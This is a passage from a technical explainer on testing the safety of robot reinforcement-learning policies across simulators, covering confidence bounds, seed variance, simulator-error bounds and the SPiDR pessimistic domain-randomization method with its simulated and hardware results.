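The experimenter also needs a rule for deciding from the measurements whether a policy passes. If the rule compares the measured average cost directly with the limit, a policy whose true cost is slightly over the limit can pass about half the time. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) instead accepts a policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. With a 95 per cent bound, an unsafe policy passes at most 5 per cent of the time. That figure applies to a single test, so an engineer who tests 20 unsafe policies could have a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one. Tangri and Calliess address this by dividing a fixed total probability of error among all the tests they will ever run.

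Comparing two policies usually takes still more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test that detects a real difference 80 per cent of the time. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent). The paper calculates an 11 per cent probability that the second policy is actually better, despite its lower success rate.

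### Episodes and seeds

Ten thousand episodes of one policy measure that policy precisely, but they give no information about what the next training run will produce. That run uses a different seed, the random number that starts training, and yields a different policy.

*DexDICE* trains each method with five seeds, runs 50 simulated episodes per seed, and pools them as 250 trials. If all 250 were free of collisions, the formula would give an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the collision rate. But suppose one training run in five produces a policy that always crashes. There is a 33 per cent chance that none of the five seeds would produce such a policy, and all 250 episodes could then be clean. For a claim about the training method, n is therefore 5, and the upper bound on the share of training runs that produce such a policy is 45 per cent.

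*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to set up robot training, counts independent training runs instead. Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty even when they all agree. The paper's 95 per cent interval for the success rate is 0 to 28 per cent when none of the ten succeed and 72 to 100 per cent when all of them do.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a bad policy. If four policies each have a cost of 5 and a fifth has a cost of 80, the mean is 20, within a budget of 25. As and colleagues report the mean with its standard error, which here would be 20 ± 15. The large error warns that costs vary widely, but a reader can't tell from it that one policy in five has a cost more than three times the budget. Listing all five costs would show this and take no more space.

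Queeney and Benosman's "percentage safe", the share of policies within budget across all test environments, makes failures easier to see, but the same five policies per task are tested in every environment, so the results aren't independent. The score also doesn't measure the size of a failure. Randomizing a parameter that the test didn't vary raised the percentage slightly but also raised the normalized average cost by 2 per cent.

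Seeds matter just as much when the training simulator is a neural network. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained two policies for the four-legged ANYmal D in the same simulator with different seeds. One fell in 12 per cent of its test episodes and the other in 54 per cent.

### Safe because it stands still

The ANYmal D audit also shows why a safety score needs a measure of task performance beside it. Simulator A was a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state and then bases further predictions on its own output. It came from a published system, the Robotic World Model. Singh trained policies in A and tested them in simulator B, a physics model of the robot that Singh built by hand in MuJoCo. Singh used no physical robot. A walking policy released by the Robotic World Model's developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in B,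 so walking there was at least possible.

In a pilot, a policy trained in the developers' network fell in 10 per cent of episodes in simulator B. Singh also built three networks from scratch using the developers' recorded data. Policies trained in these networks fell in every episode, even though their returns (total rewards) in the networks where they learned were higher, at 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for the first policy. Selecting the policy with the highest return in simulator A would therefore have meant selecting one that fell in every episode in simulator B.

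The three networks learned from a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking with no falls. They predicted falls in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in B. A safety cost that counted falls in A would therefore have been almost zero. The policies had also moved far from the recorded walking, into states where the networks' predictions were poor and their rewards too high.

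For the main comparison, Singh used the developers' network and eight compressed copies, which had fewer or less precise weights. Each network produced two policies. Four of the nine networks show the problem:

| Network | Episodes with a fall in B | Return in B | Walking scores of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' network | 37% | 16.8 | 0.610, 0.573 |
| 10% of weights removed | 38% | 9.4 | 0.249, 0.532 |
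| 50% of weights removed | 0% | 9.9 | 0.069, 0.069 |
| Recurrent layers cut to half their width | 0% | 9.7 | 0.069, 0.069 |

The policies with no falls stood still and ignored every command, so they were the safest by fall rate alone. Ranking by return didn't reveal the problem either, because their networks came third and fourth of the nine, ahead of a network whose policies could walk.

Singh then introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

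exp( −[ ‖v − v*‖² + (ω − ω*)² ] / 0.25 ),

where v and ω are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and v* and ω* are the commanded values. Every step after a fall scores zero. Averaged over 96 episodes, the developers' released policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069. Singh devised this score after noticing the motionless policies, so its success in identifying them is no surprise. It is still a sensible correction, since it penalizes both falling and refusing to walk.

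A policy can also keep its total cost low by ending an episode early. Singh trained another network on six million steps from simulator B. A policy learning inside that network gradually shortened its simulated episodes from 228 steps to 1, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking. A cost summed over one step can hardly exceed a budget. The walking score counts the time lost after a fall as failure, so a policy can't score well by falling early.

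More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' network and trained each a little further on data from B. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in B better than the original, one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. Two policies from one copy fell in 6 and 0 per cent of episodes, yet their walking scores were only about 0.08.

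These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh had only enough computing power for short training runs. Even so, the motionless policies clearly show that counting falls is not enough to judge safety. To avoid this problem, As and colleagues plot each method's safety cost against its task performance. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) also reports both safety and reward. Its method, which trains against worst-case changes in the dynamics, stayed safe in 87 per cent of test environments, compared with 80 per cent for Queeney and Benosman's RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

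### What to report

*Physical AI* cites *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* on how often robotics papers say too little about trial counts, starting conditions and failures. For a sim-to-sim safety result, a reader needs at least:

- the definition of the cost, the budget, the length of an episode and any discount factor;
- how simulator B differs from A, and what varied between episodes;
- the average cost in both simulators, with an upper confidence bound for B. The amount by which the cost in A falls short of the cost in B is the *constraint underestimation*;
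- the episode violation rate and the worst episode, with the number of episodes behind them;
- the cost of each seed's policy, as well as the average over seeds;
- task performance, alongside the score of a robot that does nothing;
- how many policies and training settings the experimenter tried in B before choosing the published ones.

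## Why can a policy be safe in one simulator and unsafe in another?

A walking policy may choose fifty actions a second, so a physics error too small to notice in one step can affect the robot's motion three thousand times a minute. Training teaches the policy to be safe only under simulator A's physics. Whether it stays safe in simulator B depends on how the errors accumulate and whether the policy learned to rely on them.

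### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot never falls in simulator A but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step in simulator B, and every step after a fall has a cost of 1. The chance of falling at each step differs by only 0.1 percentage points, but at 50 steps per second the robot in B stays up for only 20 seconds on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's expected cost is 0 in A and about 9 in B. If the limit on expected cost is 5, the policy is safe in A and unsafe in B.

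Tangri and Calliess limit how large such a difference can become with a discounted version of the simulation lemma, which they trace to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002:

|C_B(π) − C_A(π)| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) · ( ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ) ).

- C_A(π) and C_B(π) are the expected discounted costs of the same policy in the two simulators.
- c_max is the highest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor, so c_max/(1 − γ) is the highest possible total.
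- ε₀ is the total variation distance between the states in which the two simulators start a run.
- ε_T is the total variation distance between their next states after the same action in the same state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in A.

For the falling robot, c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, ε₀ = 0 and ε_T = 0.001. The bound is 100 × (0.99 × 0.001/0.01) = 9.9, out of a possible 100, which in this case is close to the true difference of 9.0.

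The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. It appears twice because an early error can affect every later step, which is also why the version for runs of H steps contains H². With γ = 0.999 and the same one-step error, the bound rises to 999 out of a possible 1,000, so it rules out almost nothing.

The bound applies whether the policy's cost rises or falls between simulators, but only a rise is dangerous. If training simulator A is pessimistic and makes the robot fall more often than test simulator B does, the cost drops in the test. Tangri and Calliess made their training simulators optimistic so that a policy could look safer in training than it was.

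ε_T is an average over the states the policy visits in A, so errors in other states don't affect it. Simulator A can model a robot on its back very badly without giving misleading results about a policy that never falls, provided it accurately models the steps that could lead to a fall. The distance between two simulators therefore depends on the policy, and they may give nearly the same results for a slow walk but very different results for a run.

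### Measuring the error as a distance

Because total variation distance can be 1 even for nearly identical simulators, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance in Lemma 4.1 of their paper on SPiDR:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] + E_ξ E_(s,a)[ γ·L_C/(1 − γ) · D_W(s, a) ].

The left side is the policy's cost on the real system. The first term on the right is its average cost over the randomized training simulators. The second term accounts for the error in the simulators' physics, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in those simulators. The same inequality holds if a test simulator replaces the real system.

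D_W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next states. If each set of possible next states is represented as a pile of sand, heaped highest where the next state is most probable, this is the least average distance the sand has to move to turn one pile into the other. For example, if one simulator puts a joint at 0.50 or 0.52 radians with equal probability, and another puts it at 0.51 or 0.53 with equal probability, the distance is 0.01 radians. For two simulators without randomness, it is the distance between their next states.

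L_C is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If L_C is 50 per radian, moving a joint by 0.002 radians (about a tenth of a degree) changes the future cost by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, an error of that size at every step can add 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 to the total cost, the same allowance as for the falling robot.

The lemma assumes that D_W and L_C are finite. The first assumption is mild, but the second is harder to justify for walking robots. A robot teetering on two feet may recover from one posture and fall from another that is almost identical, so its future cost can change very steeply. The cost function that As and colleagues chose for the Unitree Go1 causes a more basic problem. It jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint enters the outer quarter of its range, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Strictly,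 the lemma doesn't cover their Go1 experiment. A cost that rose gradually near the limit would remove the jump, but the future cost could still change steeply when the robot is teetering.

### Turning the bound into a penalty

To use the lemma in training, As and colleagues convert its error allowance into a penalty on each step's cost. The formula they print for this penalty is too large. The allowance belongs to the total cost, and an extra cost of x per step adds x/(1 − γ) to the total. The correct penalty per step is therefore

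γ·L_C·D_W,

but the paper has γ·L_C·D_W/(1 − γ), which is 100 times larger when γ = 0.99. In the example above, the correct penalty of 0.099 per step adds 9.9 to the total. The printed one adds 990, almost ten times the highest cost that any policy could incur.

The error makes the penalty larger than necessary, so any policy that still stays within the budget is safe if the lemma's assumptions hold, though there may be no such policy. The error matters little for the paper's experiments, because As and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty instead of calculating it from the formula.

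### What nobody can measure without the robot

An engineer can measure a policy's cost in simulator A and record which states it visits there. The other quantities in these bounds depend on the real physics. Estimating ε₀ requires knowing how real runs start, and estimating ε_T and D_W requires knowing the real next state after each action. L_C depends on future costs under the real dynamics. In a sim-to-sim test, the engineer can estimate all of them by putting both simulators in the same state, applying the same action and comparing the results. But those estimates measure the gap between A and B, and the gap between A and the real robot may be larger or smaller.

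As and colleagues replace the unknown error with something they can compute, the disagreement among the randomized simulators. They apply the same action in n simulators and calculate v, the variance of the next states, summed over all coordinates. Under further assumptions, they prove that with high probability the largest error of any simulator in the family satisfies

D_W ≤ C₁·v + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

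where C₁ to C₄ don't depend on the unknown real physics, except through ε. The last two terms shrink as n grows, because more simulators give a better estimate of the variance. As and colleagues describe the ε term as "irreducible model mismatch". It covers the distance between the real dynamics and the whole randomized family, and adding simulators from the same family does not reduce it. If every simulator in the family has rigid legs, a thousand of them will agree about how a rigid leg moves, and their disagreement gives no warning that the real leg bends.

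The proof assumes a limit on ε rather than estimating it. It measures ε by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each outcome is under two sets of dynamics. This divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that the simulators rule out. A real motor with a lag can produce such a state when every simulator delivers torque instantly. The guarantee is therefore most likely to fail when the mismatch is structural.

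A stronger penalty can make up for a modest ε. Because As and colleagues assume that the simulators always disagree at least a little, multiplying v by a large enough λ covers the missing part of the error. But choosing λ from the theorem requires a value for ε, which can come only from robot data or an engineer's judgment.

### An average over simulators can hide a dangerous one

Domain randomization can produce an unsafe policy even if one of the training simulators matches the robot perfectly, because the constraint applies only to the average cost across simulators. For example, if the limit is 20, a policy with a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 60 in a tenth averages 15, so it satisfies the constraint even if the robot behaves like the tenth.

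The room left under the cost limit makes matters worse, because the learning algorithm can use it to earn more reward. If running faster earns more reward and is risky only in the tenth world, the algorithm can let the cost there keep rising. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the highest possible total is 100. Even if the policy reached that total in the tenth world by committing a violation at every step, the average across all the worlds would be only 19.

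Limiting the average cost provides some protection. Costs can't be negative, so if the average is within the budget of 20, no more than a third of the training worlds can have a cost of 60 or more. But a chance of up to one in three of reaching triple the budget is poor protection for a robot, and even that figure assumes that the robot resembles a random draw from the training worlds. Requiring the policy to meet the budget in every training world would rule out overruns in those worlds, but it would make the robot slower or more cautious. It also wouldn't help with a robot unlike any of the ten training worlds.

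As and colleagues give an example in which averaging plays no part, since all the training simulators are identical. A policy makes one choice between two actions. Each action leads either to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a harmless state with neither. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of one percentage point, the numbers are:

| | Chance of the costly state, simulators | Expected cost, simulators | Chance of the costly state, real system | Expected cost, real system |
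|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 51% | 50.49 | 52% | 51.48 |
| Second action | 50% | 49.50 | 51% | 50.49 |

The budget is 50.49. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation, but on the real system the policy exceeds the budget by 2 per cent. Any optimistic error in the simulator, however small, would have caused a violation. The second action would have been safe both in simulation and on the real system. Constrained training often pushes a policy to the edge of its budget because using the last of the allowed risk still earns some reward, and this leaves no margin for errors in the physics.

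### Training favours policies that benefit from errors

So far the errors have been an accident that befalls a finished policy, but training can also seek them out. A learning algorithm tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, whether a high score comes from good walking or from a mistake in the simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. They define it as

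b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, Ĵₙ(θ) is its average reward in n randomly drawn training worlds, and J(θ) is its average over all the worlds that could have been drawn. The E averages over the possible draws. The bias is never negative. The policy that looks best in a particular sample usually owes part of its lead to that sample, so its score there is on average too high.

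The same selection effect can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose an engineer has twenty policies, each with a true cost of 12, and the budget is 10. Errors in the simulated worlds shift each policy's measured cost up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one policy appears to meet the budget, and the lowest measured cost is 8.3 on average. If the engineer picks the policy with the lowest measured cost, its true cost is still 12, which is over the budget.

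Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and has to choose one spring setting that keeps the flight as low as possible on average. Gravity and the catapult differ between the planets, and the person has only a random sample of past launches to go on. With 30 launches in the sample, the bias is about 0.9 metres, which means the lowest average height in the sample is about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can truly achieve. A larger sample reduces the bias because its proportions of Mars and Venus launches get closer to the true ones.

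Training in more simulators reduces the bias, but it doesn't correct structural errors that the simulators share. If every simulator models the legs as rigid, the bias falls to zero as the number of simulators grows without limit, but a policy can still depend on the legs being rigid. Muratore and colleagues make the broader point that a learner can exploit any flaw in the physics that raises its score, and that the resulting policy can damage a robot. Singh's policies for the ANYmal D did something similar when they moved into states where the learned simulator's rewards were too high.

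An engineer might estimate ε_T from the average error between two simulators on ordinary walking data and get 0.001. If training has steered the policy towards states where simulator A's errors favour it, the error on the states the policy visits could be much larger.

Muratore and colleagues tested transfer on two physical devices, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained with domain randomization worked in most cases. The trials measured task success rather than safety, and they don't show whether the failed policies had exploited errors in the simulator or were just fragile.

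### How a policy can exploit contact

Physics engines approximate contact between foot and floor heavily, which leaves many errors for a policy to exploit. For example, an engine might treat the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and advance in steps of 5 milliseconds. A foot coming down at 2 metres per second moves 1 centimetre per step, so it can be that deep in the floor before the engine detects contact. At that depth, the floor pushes back with 100 newtons. As it pushes the foot out, it can release up to half a joule (½ × 10,000 × 0.01²) of energy that the foot never put in.

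Half a joule would lift a 12-kilogram robot by about 4 millimetres, and the robot could gain that much at every footfall. A policy rewarded for speed may therefore learn to stamp. In an engine with steps of 1 millisecond, the foot is at most 2 millimetres into the ground at first contact and can gain only 0.02 joules. Without the extra energy, the same gait may make the robot trip or swing its legs past their limits. Engines with simplified friction also give the robot an unrealistic advantage, because its feet grip better when they push diagonally.

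These calculations show that the energy is available, but not whether a particular policy uses it. An engineer can check by rerunning the policy in simulator A with a shorter time step. The robot, the floor and the equations stay the same, so if the policy performs much worse, it was relying on the approximation.

### Limits that a robot must never cross

How much a given error matters depends on the kind of limit. Over a run of 100 steps, or two seconds, the falling robot in simulator B has an average undiscounted cost of 4.8, well within an average budget of 10. But it falls in about 9 per cent of runs, so it would fail a rule requiring at least 97.5 per cent of runs to have no violations.

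Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) argue in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* that a policy's performance on cumulative limits degrades gradually when the dynamics change, but that this need not be true of strict limits. If a robot drifts over a boundary for three steps, it adds 3 to a cumulative cost, which can still stay within a budget of 25, but under a strict limit the whole run fails.

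They study a drone that trains in a *reduced-order model*, a simulator that leaves out part of the machine's motion. In this model, the drone takes up any pitch angle the policy commands instantly. In the full model, a separate low-level controller has to turn the drone to that angle, which takes time. The omission resembles that of a simulator with instant motor torque. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the drone stays in the safe region for an entire run in the full model:

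P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δ − L·(e₀ + β·D)/(1 − α).

- δ is the probability of a violation that training allows in the reduced model.
- e₀ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual angle.
- α is the fraction of that difference that remains after each step, so a slow controller has an α close to 1.
- D is the total amount by which the policy changes its commands during the run, and β is how much of each change turns into new error.
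- L is how much the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity change per radian of angle error.

The proof adds up the one-step errors, as in the bound for average costs. Suppose δ = 0.025, e₀ = 0, β = 0.5, L = 0.1 and the commands change by 1 radian in total. If the controller halves its error at every step (α = 0.5), the guaranteed probability is 87.5 per cent. If it removes only a tenth of the error per step (α = 0.9), the guarantee drops to 47.5 per cent. Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating with a stricter δ in training, but even a δ of zero would raise the second figure to only 50 per cent.

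They then tested one policy with low-level controllers of varying quality, entirely in simulation. The drone had to reach a point on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot was a violation. They ran each controller from 100 starting conditions. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow to respond and weakly damped, and these controllers also followed the commanded angle worst.

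The experiment supports the claim that poor tracking makes a strict limit unsafe, but it doesn't test the theorem's numbers. The theorem requires an expected total of at most 0.025 unsafe steps per run. The training code applied that limit to the average per step, so it would have allowed about five unsafe steps in a run of 200. The drone's equations also contain no random noise, so the total variation distance is 1 for any angle error, however small, and no finite L exists. Even 100 runs without a violation leave an upper bound of 3.0 per cent on the violation rate, slightly above the 2.5 per cent that training was supposed to allow.

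## What happens when one safety method is tested both between simulators and on robots?

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) is a training method that As and colleagues tested on six simulated tasks and two physical machines, a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1. In their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they claim provable guarantees and safe behaviour on real hardware. The guarantees depend on quantities that nobody can measure without the robot, so the evidence for SPiDR comes mostly from its experiments.

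### A charge for disagreement

Domain randomization already runs many simulators with different physical parameters. SPiDR also compares their predictions. If the simulators disagree about what an action will do, SPiDR raises the cost of that action, on the reasoning that the real robot's behaviour is least certain there. Training works as follows:

1. Draw many sets of physical parameters at random and start a simulated robot with each, as in ordinary domain randomization.
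2. At each control step, let the policy choose an action.
3. Apply the same action from the same state in an ensemble of n other randomized simulators, and record the next state that each one predicts.
4. Compute the variance of the predictions for every coordinate of the state, and add the variances up to get v.
5. Charge the policy the ordinary cost plus a penalty, c + λv, and continue the run in the original simulator.
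6. Train the policy with any method for constrained problems, so that the average total charge stays within the budget.

Suppose four simulators predict that a knee will be at 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 radians after the next step. The variance is 0.0005, so with λ = 50 the step gets an extra penalty of 0.025. If the predictions were twice as far apart, the extra penalty would be four times as large.

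Small penalties matter because they are added at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 10, consider a gait with a simulated cost of 6 and an average v of 0.001. The penalty adds 0.05 per step, or 5 in total after discounting, which raises the cost to 11 and puts the gait over budget. A steadier gait with the same simulated cost and an average v of 0.0006 has a total cost of 9 and stays within budget. Training therefore favours the steadier gait, although both gaits break the joint limits equally often in simulation.

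As and colleagues mapped v for a simulated cart and pole. It generally rose with the strength of the push on the cart. For any nonzero push, it peaked when the pole was near upright, where a small error determines which way the pole falls. In a simulated run of a quadruped, v jumped when the robot stumbled or flipped.

As printed, the formula adds the variance of joint angles to the variance of joint velocities, although the two have different units. The velocities usually span a wider numerical range, so they probably dominate v unless someone rescales them. The right λ then depends on the units as well as the robot.

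The penalty can make a policy too cautious. As and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may avoid rewarding behaviour that is safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. If no policy can keep the total charge within the budget, the only remedies they see are a better simulator or careful learning on the real system.

Because SPiDR changes only the cost, it works with different training algorithms. Most of the experiments use SAC, which learns from stored experience, and some use PPO, which needs fresh experience for every update. To enforce the budget, As and colleagues add one of three methods. CRPO estimates the policy's cost before each update, then tries to lower the cost if the estimate is over budget and raise the reward if it isn't. A primal-dual method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and increases the weight while the policy is over budget. The third method, SauteRL,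 keeps a running count of the cost.

### Six simulated tests

Five of the six simulated tasks use held-out parameters. In PointGoal2, a small robot must reach a goal without entering hazard zones or disturbing loose vases. During training, the damping that slows the robot stays at its nominal value. The test draws the damping for driving from 0.6 to 1.0 times that value and raises the mass by up to 5 per cent.

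These changes affect the robot's motion more than their size suggests. If damping is the only resistance, a robot with the lowest damping and the highest mass has a top speed two-thirds higher than in training. When it cuts the power at top speed, it coasts almost three times as far, so a robot whose policy learned to stop just short of a hazard zone would roll into it.

Four tasks come from RWRL, the suite that Queeney and Benosman also used. The table lists the main differences between training and test. A motor's gear is the factor that converts a command into force. Ranges marked × multiply the nominal value, and the others add to it.

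| Task | What incurs a cost | Randomized in training | Fixed in training, varied in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | Disturbing vases, entering hazard zones | Motor gears | Damping, × 0.6 to 1.0 for driving and × 0.7 to 1.0 for turning; mass, × 1.00 to 1.05 |
| CartpoleSwingup | Moving the cart too far | Motor gear | Pole length, −0.25 to 0.25 |
| WalkerWalk | Moving a joint too fast | Motor gear | Torso length, −0.75 to 0.75 |
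| QuadrupedRun | Bending a joint too far | Gears for lifting and extending the legs | Torso density, −300 to 300; friction, −0.95 to 0; turning gear, × 0.5 to 2.0 |
| HumanoidWalk | Bending a joint too far | Hip gears | Friction, −0.05 to 0.05; knee gear, −40 to 40 |
| RaceCar | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | Throttle parameter | Tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, which the training simulator lacks |

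The pole's range matches Queeney and Benosman's. The quadruped's density varies less than in their tests, by 300 rather than 500, but its friction and turning strength change too. The two papers may use different scales for the walker, because subtracting 0.75 from Queeney and Benosman's nominal torso length of 0.30 would give a negative length.

As and colleagues draw the test values at random from these ranges, so each measured cost is an average over many versions of the robot. A policy could therefore pass even if it exceeds the budget on the heaviest, least damped robot. Queeney and Benosman's detailed charts would show such a failure.

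RaceCar's training and test simulators differ in structure. The training simulator uses a simplified bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and ignores the interaction between tyres and ground. The test simulator adds tyre forces. For example, a car following a circle of radius 0.5 metres at 3 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 18 metres per second squared, but tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can supply only about 9.8. The car in the training simulator can still make this turn, but a real car would slide wide and may hit an obstacle.

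As and colleagues compared SPiDR with three alternatives: training in a single nominal simulator, plain domain randomization, and RAMU. They write on the project's website that they first checked whether domain randomization alone would keep policies safe. Domain randomization and nominal training both exceeded the budget on all six tasks, while SPiDR stayed within it every time.

Domain randomization failed as the theory predicts. In every task, its cost rose more between training and test than SPiDR's did, so its training cost was a poor guide to its test cost. As and colleagues also checked whether SPiDR's penalty was large enough to cover the change in cost, as intended. It was on all six tasks, though only barely on HumanoidWalk. This is weaker support for v than it may seem, because As and colleagues choose λ, and a large enough λ can make almost any measure of disagreement cover the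 change.

SPiDR and RAMU performed about equally well on the RWRL tasks, but on RaceCar only SPiDR met the budget. RAMU had an advantage on RWRL because Queeney and Benosman had developed and tested it on three of the four tasks. According to As and colleagues, SPiDR also earned rewards competitive with the best achievable in the test environment, both on RaceCar and on the three walking and running tasks, so its safety did not come from doing very little.

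### Wider ranges and larger ensembles

To test whether domain randomization failed on RaceCar because its training range was too narrow, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive. They used ranges of 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9. The policies exceeded the budget at every width.

The experiment's design suggests two reasons. The training car's tyres are unrealistic at every throttle setting, so the policy is never trained on skids. The ranges are also all centred on 0.5, so each wider range adds as many slow cars as fast ones, and the constraint applies to the average over all of them. The experiment covers only one parameter of one vehicle, and As and colleagues accept that wider ranges could improve safety on other problems.

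SPiDR's simulators have no tyre forces either. The most likely reason it still succeeded on RaceCar is that its penalty discourages fast driving. If the simulators differ in how much speed a throttle command produces, their predictions spread further apart as the command gets stronger. Halving the command would cut the variance from this source to a quarter. Slower driving also prevents skids, even though nothing in training represents them. As and colleagues describe SPiDR's policies on the physical car as slower and more conservative, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

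If that is right, SPiDR protects against an effect missing from all the simulators only when they disagree in the same situations where they are all wrong. Fast driving is one such situation. But the simulators might agree about slow, careful movements even if they all leave out a joint that sticks, just as comparing simulators with rigid legs does not reveal that a real leg bends.

Ensemble size matters up to a point. As and colleagues tested ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 simulators on WalkerWalk, QuadrupedRun and HumanoidWalk. With eight or more simulators, SPiDR stayed within the budget on all three tasks, and larger ensembles had little effect on the reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization, because a graphics card can run the simulators in parallel.

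Very small ensembles fail because they underestimate the variance between simulators. With one simulator the variance is zero, so the method is the same as plain domain randomization. The paper's proof divides by n when calculating the variance, so v averages (n − 1)/n of the true value. Two simulators therefore capture half of the true variance, eight capture 88 per cent and 32 capture 97 per cent. This may explain why eight were enough, and suggests that a larger λ could partly make up for a smaller ensemble.

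As and colleagues tested the choice of λ on CartpoleBalance, in which the policy keeps a pole upright. They varied λ from 0 to 0.95 and changed the motor gear by different amounts. With λ = 0.6, the policies met the budget for every size of change, though they earned less reward. With PPO and SauteRL on the same task, any λ above 0.01 was enough. On the physical race car, they used λ = 45. An engineer therefore has to find a new value for each robot.

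In CartpoleSwingup, the method also kept the policy within the budget under changed dynamics when the policy had only camera images. The policy received three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the simulator computed v from the true positions and velocities. Training for a million steps took 33 minutes, compared with 30 without the penalty.

### On the race car and the Go1

The physical race car has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles made of tyres. Motion-capture cameras measure its position and orientation, and a filter estimates its speed. The car incurs a cost equal to its kinetic energy at every step inside one of three obstacle zones, and a cost of 1 at every step outside the arena. As and colleagues ran five trials per policy, all starting from roughly the same place. Da and colleagues would probably class this as a scaled-down physical test, because the arena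 is small and the cameras supply information that a car on a road would lack.

The Go1's cost is the number of steps in which a joint is near its limit. The robot receives random commands of up to 0.45 metres per second forwards or backwards, 0.2 metres per second sideways and 1.3 radians per second in rotation. It follows each command for 1,000 control steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, then a slightly altered reverse of that command for another 1,000. Each policy had ten trials.

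For both robots, domain randomization met the budget in the training simulator but far exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR met the budget both in the simulator and on the hardware. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC, they got the same result.

On the car, SPiDR was safer than domain randomization and also better at the task, because domain randomization produced faster policies that often overshot the goal. On the Go1 quadruped, both methods lost about the same amount of reward in moving from simulation to the robot, so the domain randomization policies walked about as well as SPiDR's, but they pushed the joints too far. Measuring only how well the robot followed commands would not have revealed this problem.

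RAMU failed more visibly, following the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of its Go1 trials and falling in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. As and colleagues say on the project's website that the safety results cover five seeds with several runs each. If RAMU also had five policies and ten trials for each, 12 per cent is six successes in 50. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the 50 trials come from only five training runs, so SPiDR's clean record is much weaker evidence of what a sixth training run would produce.

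The comparison is less informative about why RAMU failed. As and colleagues ran it with its default settings and in a single nominal simulator, as its published version prescribes. They suspect that the main problem was the lack of domain randomization, and note that an engineer could combine RAMU with it. The other results fit this suspicion. Domain randomization alone kept the robot walking but not within its joint limits, and SPiDR, which adds a penalty to domain randomization, achieved both. Randomization may keep the Go1 walking, and the penalty may keep its joints within their limits. Testing RAMU with domain randomization on the same robot would show whether RAMU's way of handling uncertainty is at fault.

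### Choosing the penalty on the robot

SPiDR's hardware results depend on λ, and As and colleagues used the robots to choose it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Record the typical size of v during training. A rough figure is enough.
2. Choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost of a violation. If v is typically around 0.02, for example, λ should be around 50.
3. Train policies with several values in that range and test the one with the largest λ on the robot first. Then move to smaller values until the measured cost is close to the budget.

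The race car experiments used λ = 0 (plain domain randomization), 45, 55, 60 and 65. At λ = 45, the smallest positive value tested, the car stayed within the budget and still reached its goal efficiently.

As and colleagues call SPiDR zero-shot because no policy learns from robot data and the first one deployed has the largest penalty. They argue that this first policy is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. "Zero-shot" is a fair description of the first deployment, but an engineer has to judge beforehand whether λ is large enough, and the second step compares the penalty only with the cost, not with the simulator's error. The policy they finally recommend is zero-shot in a weaker sense, because earlier trials on the same robot helped select it.

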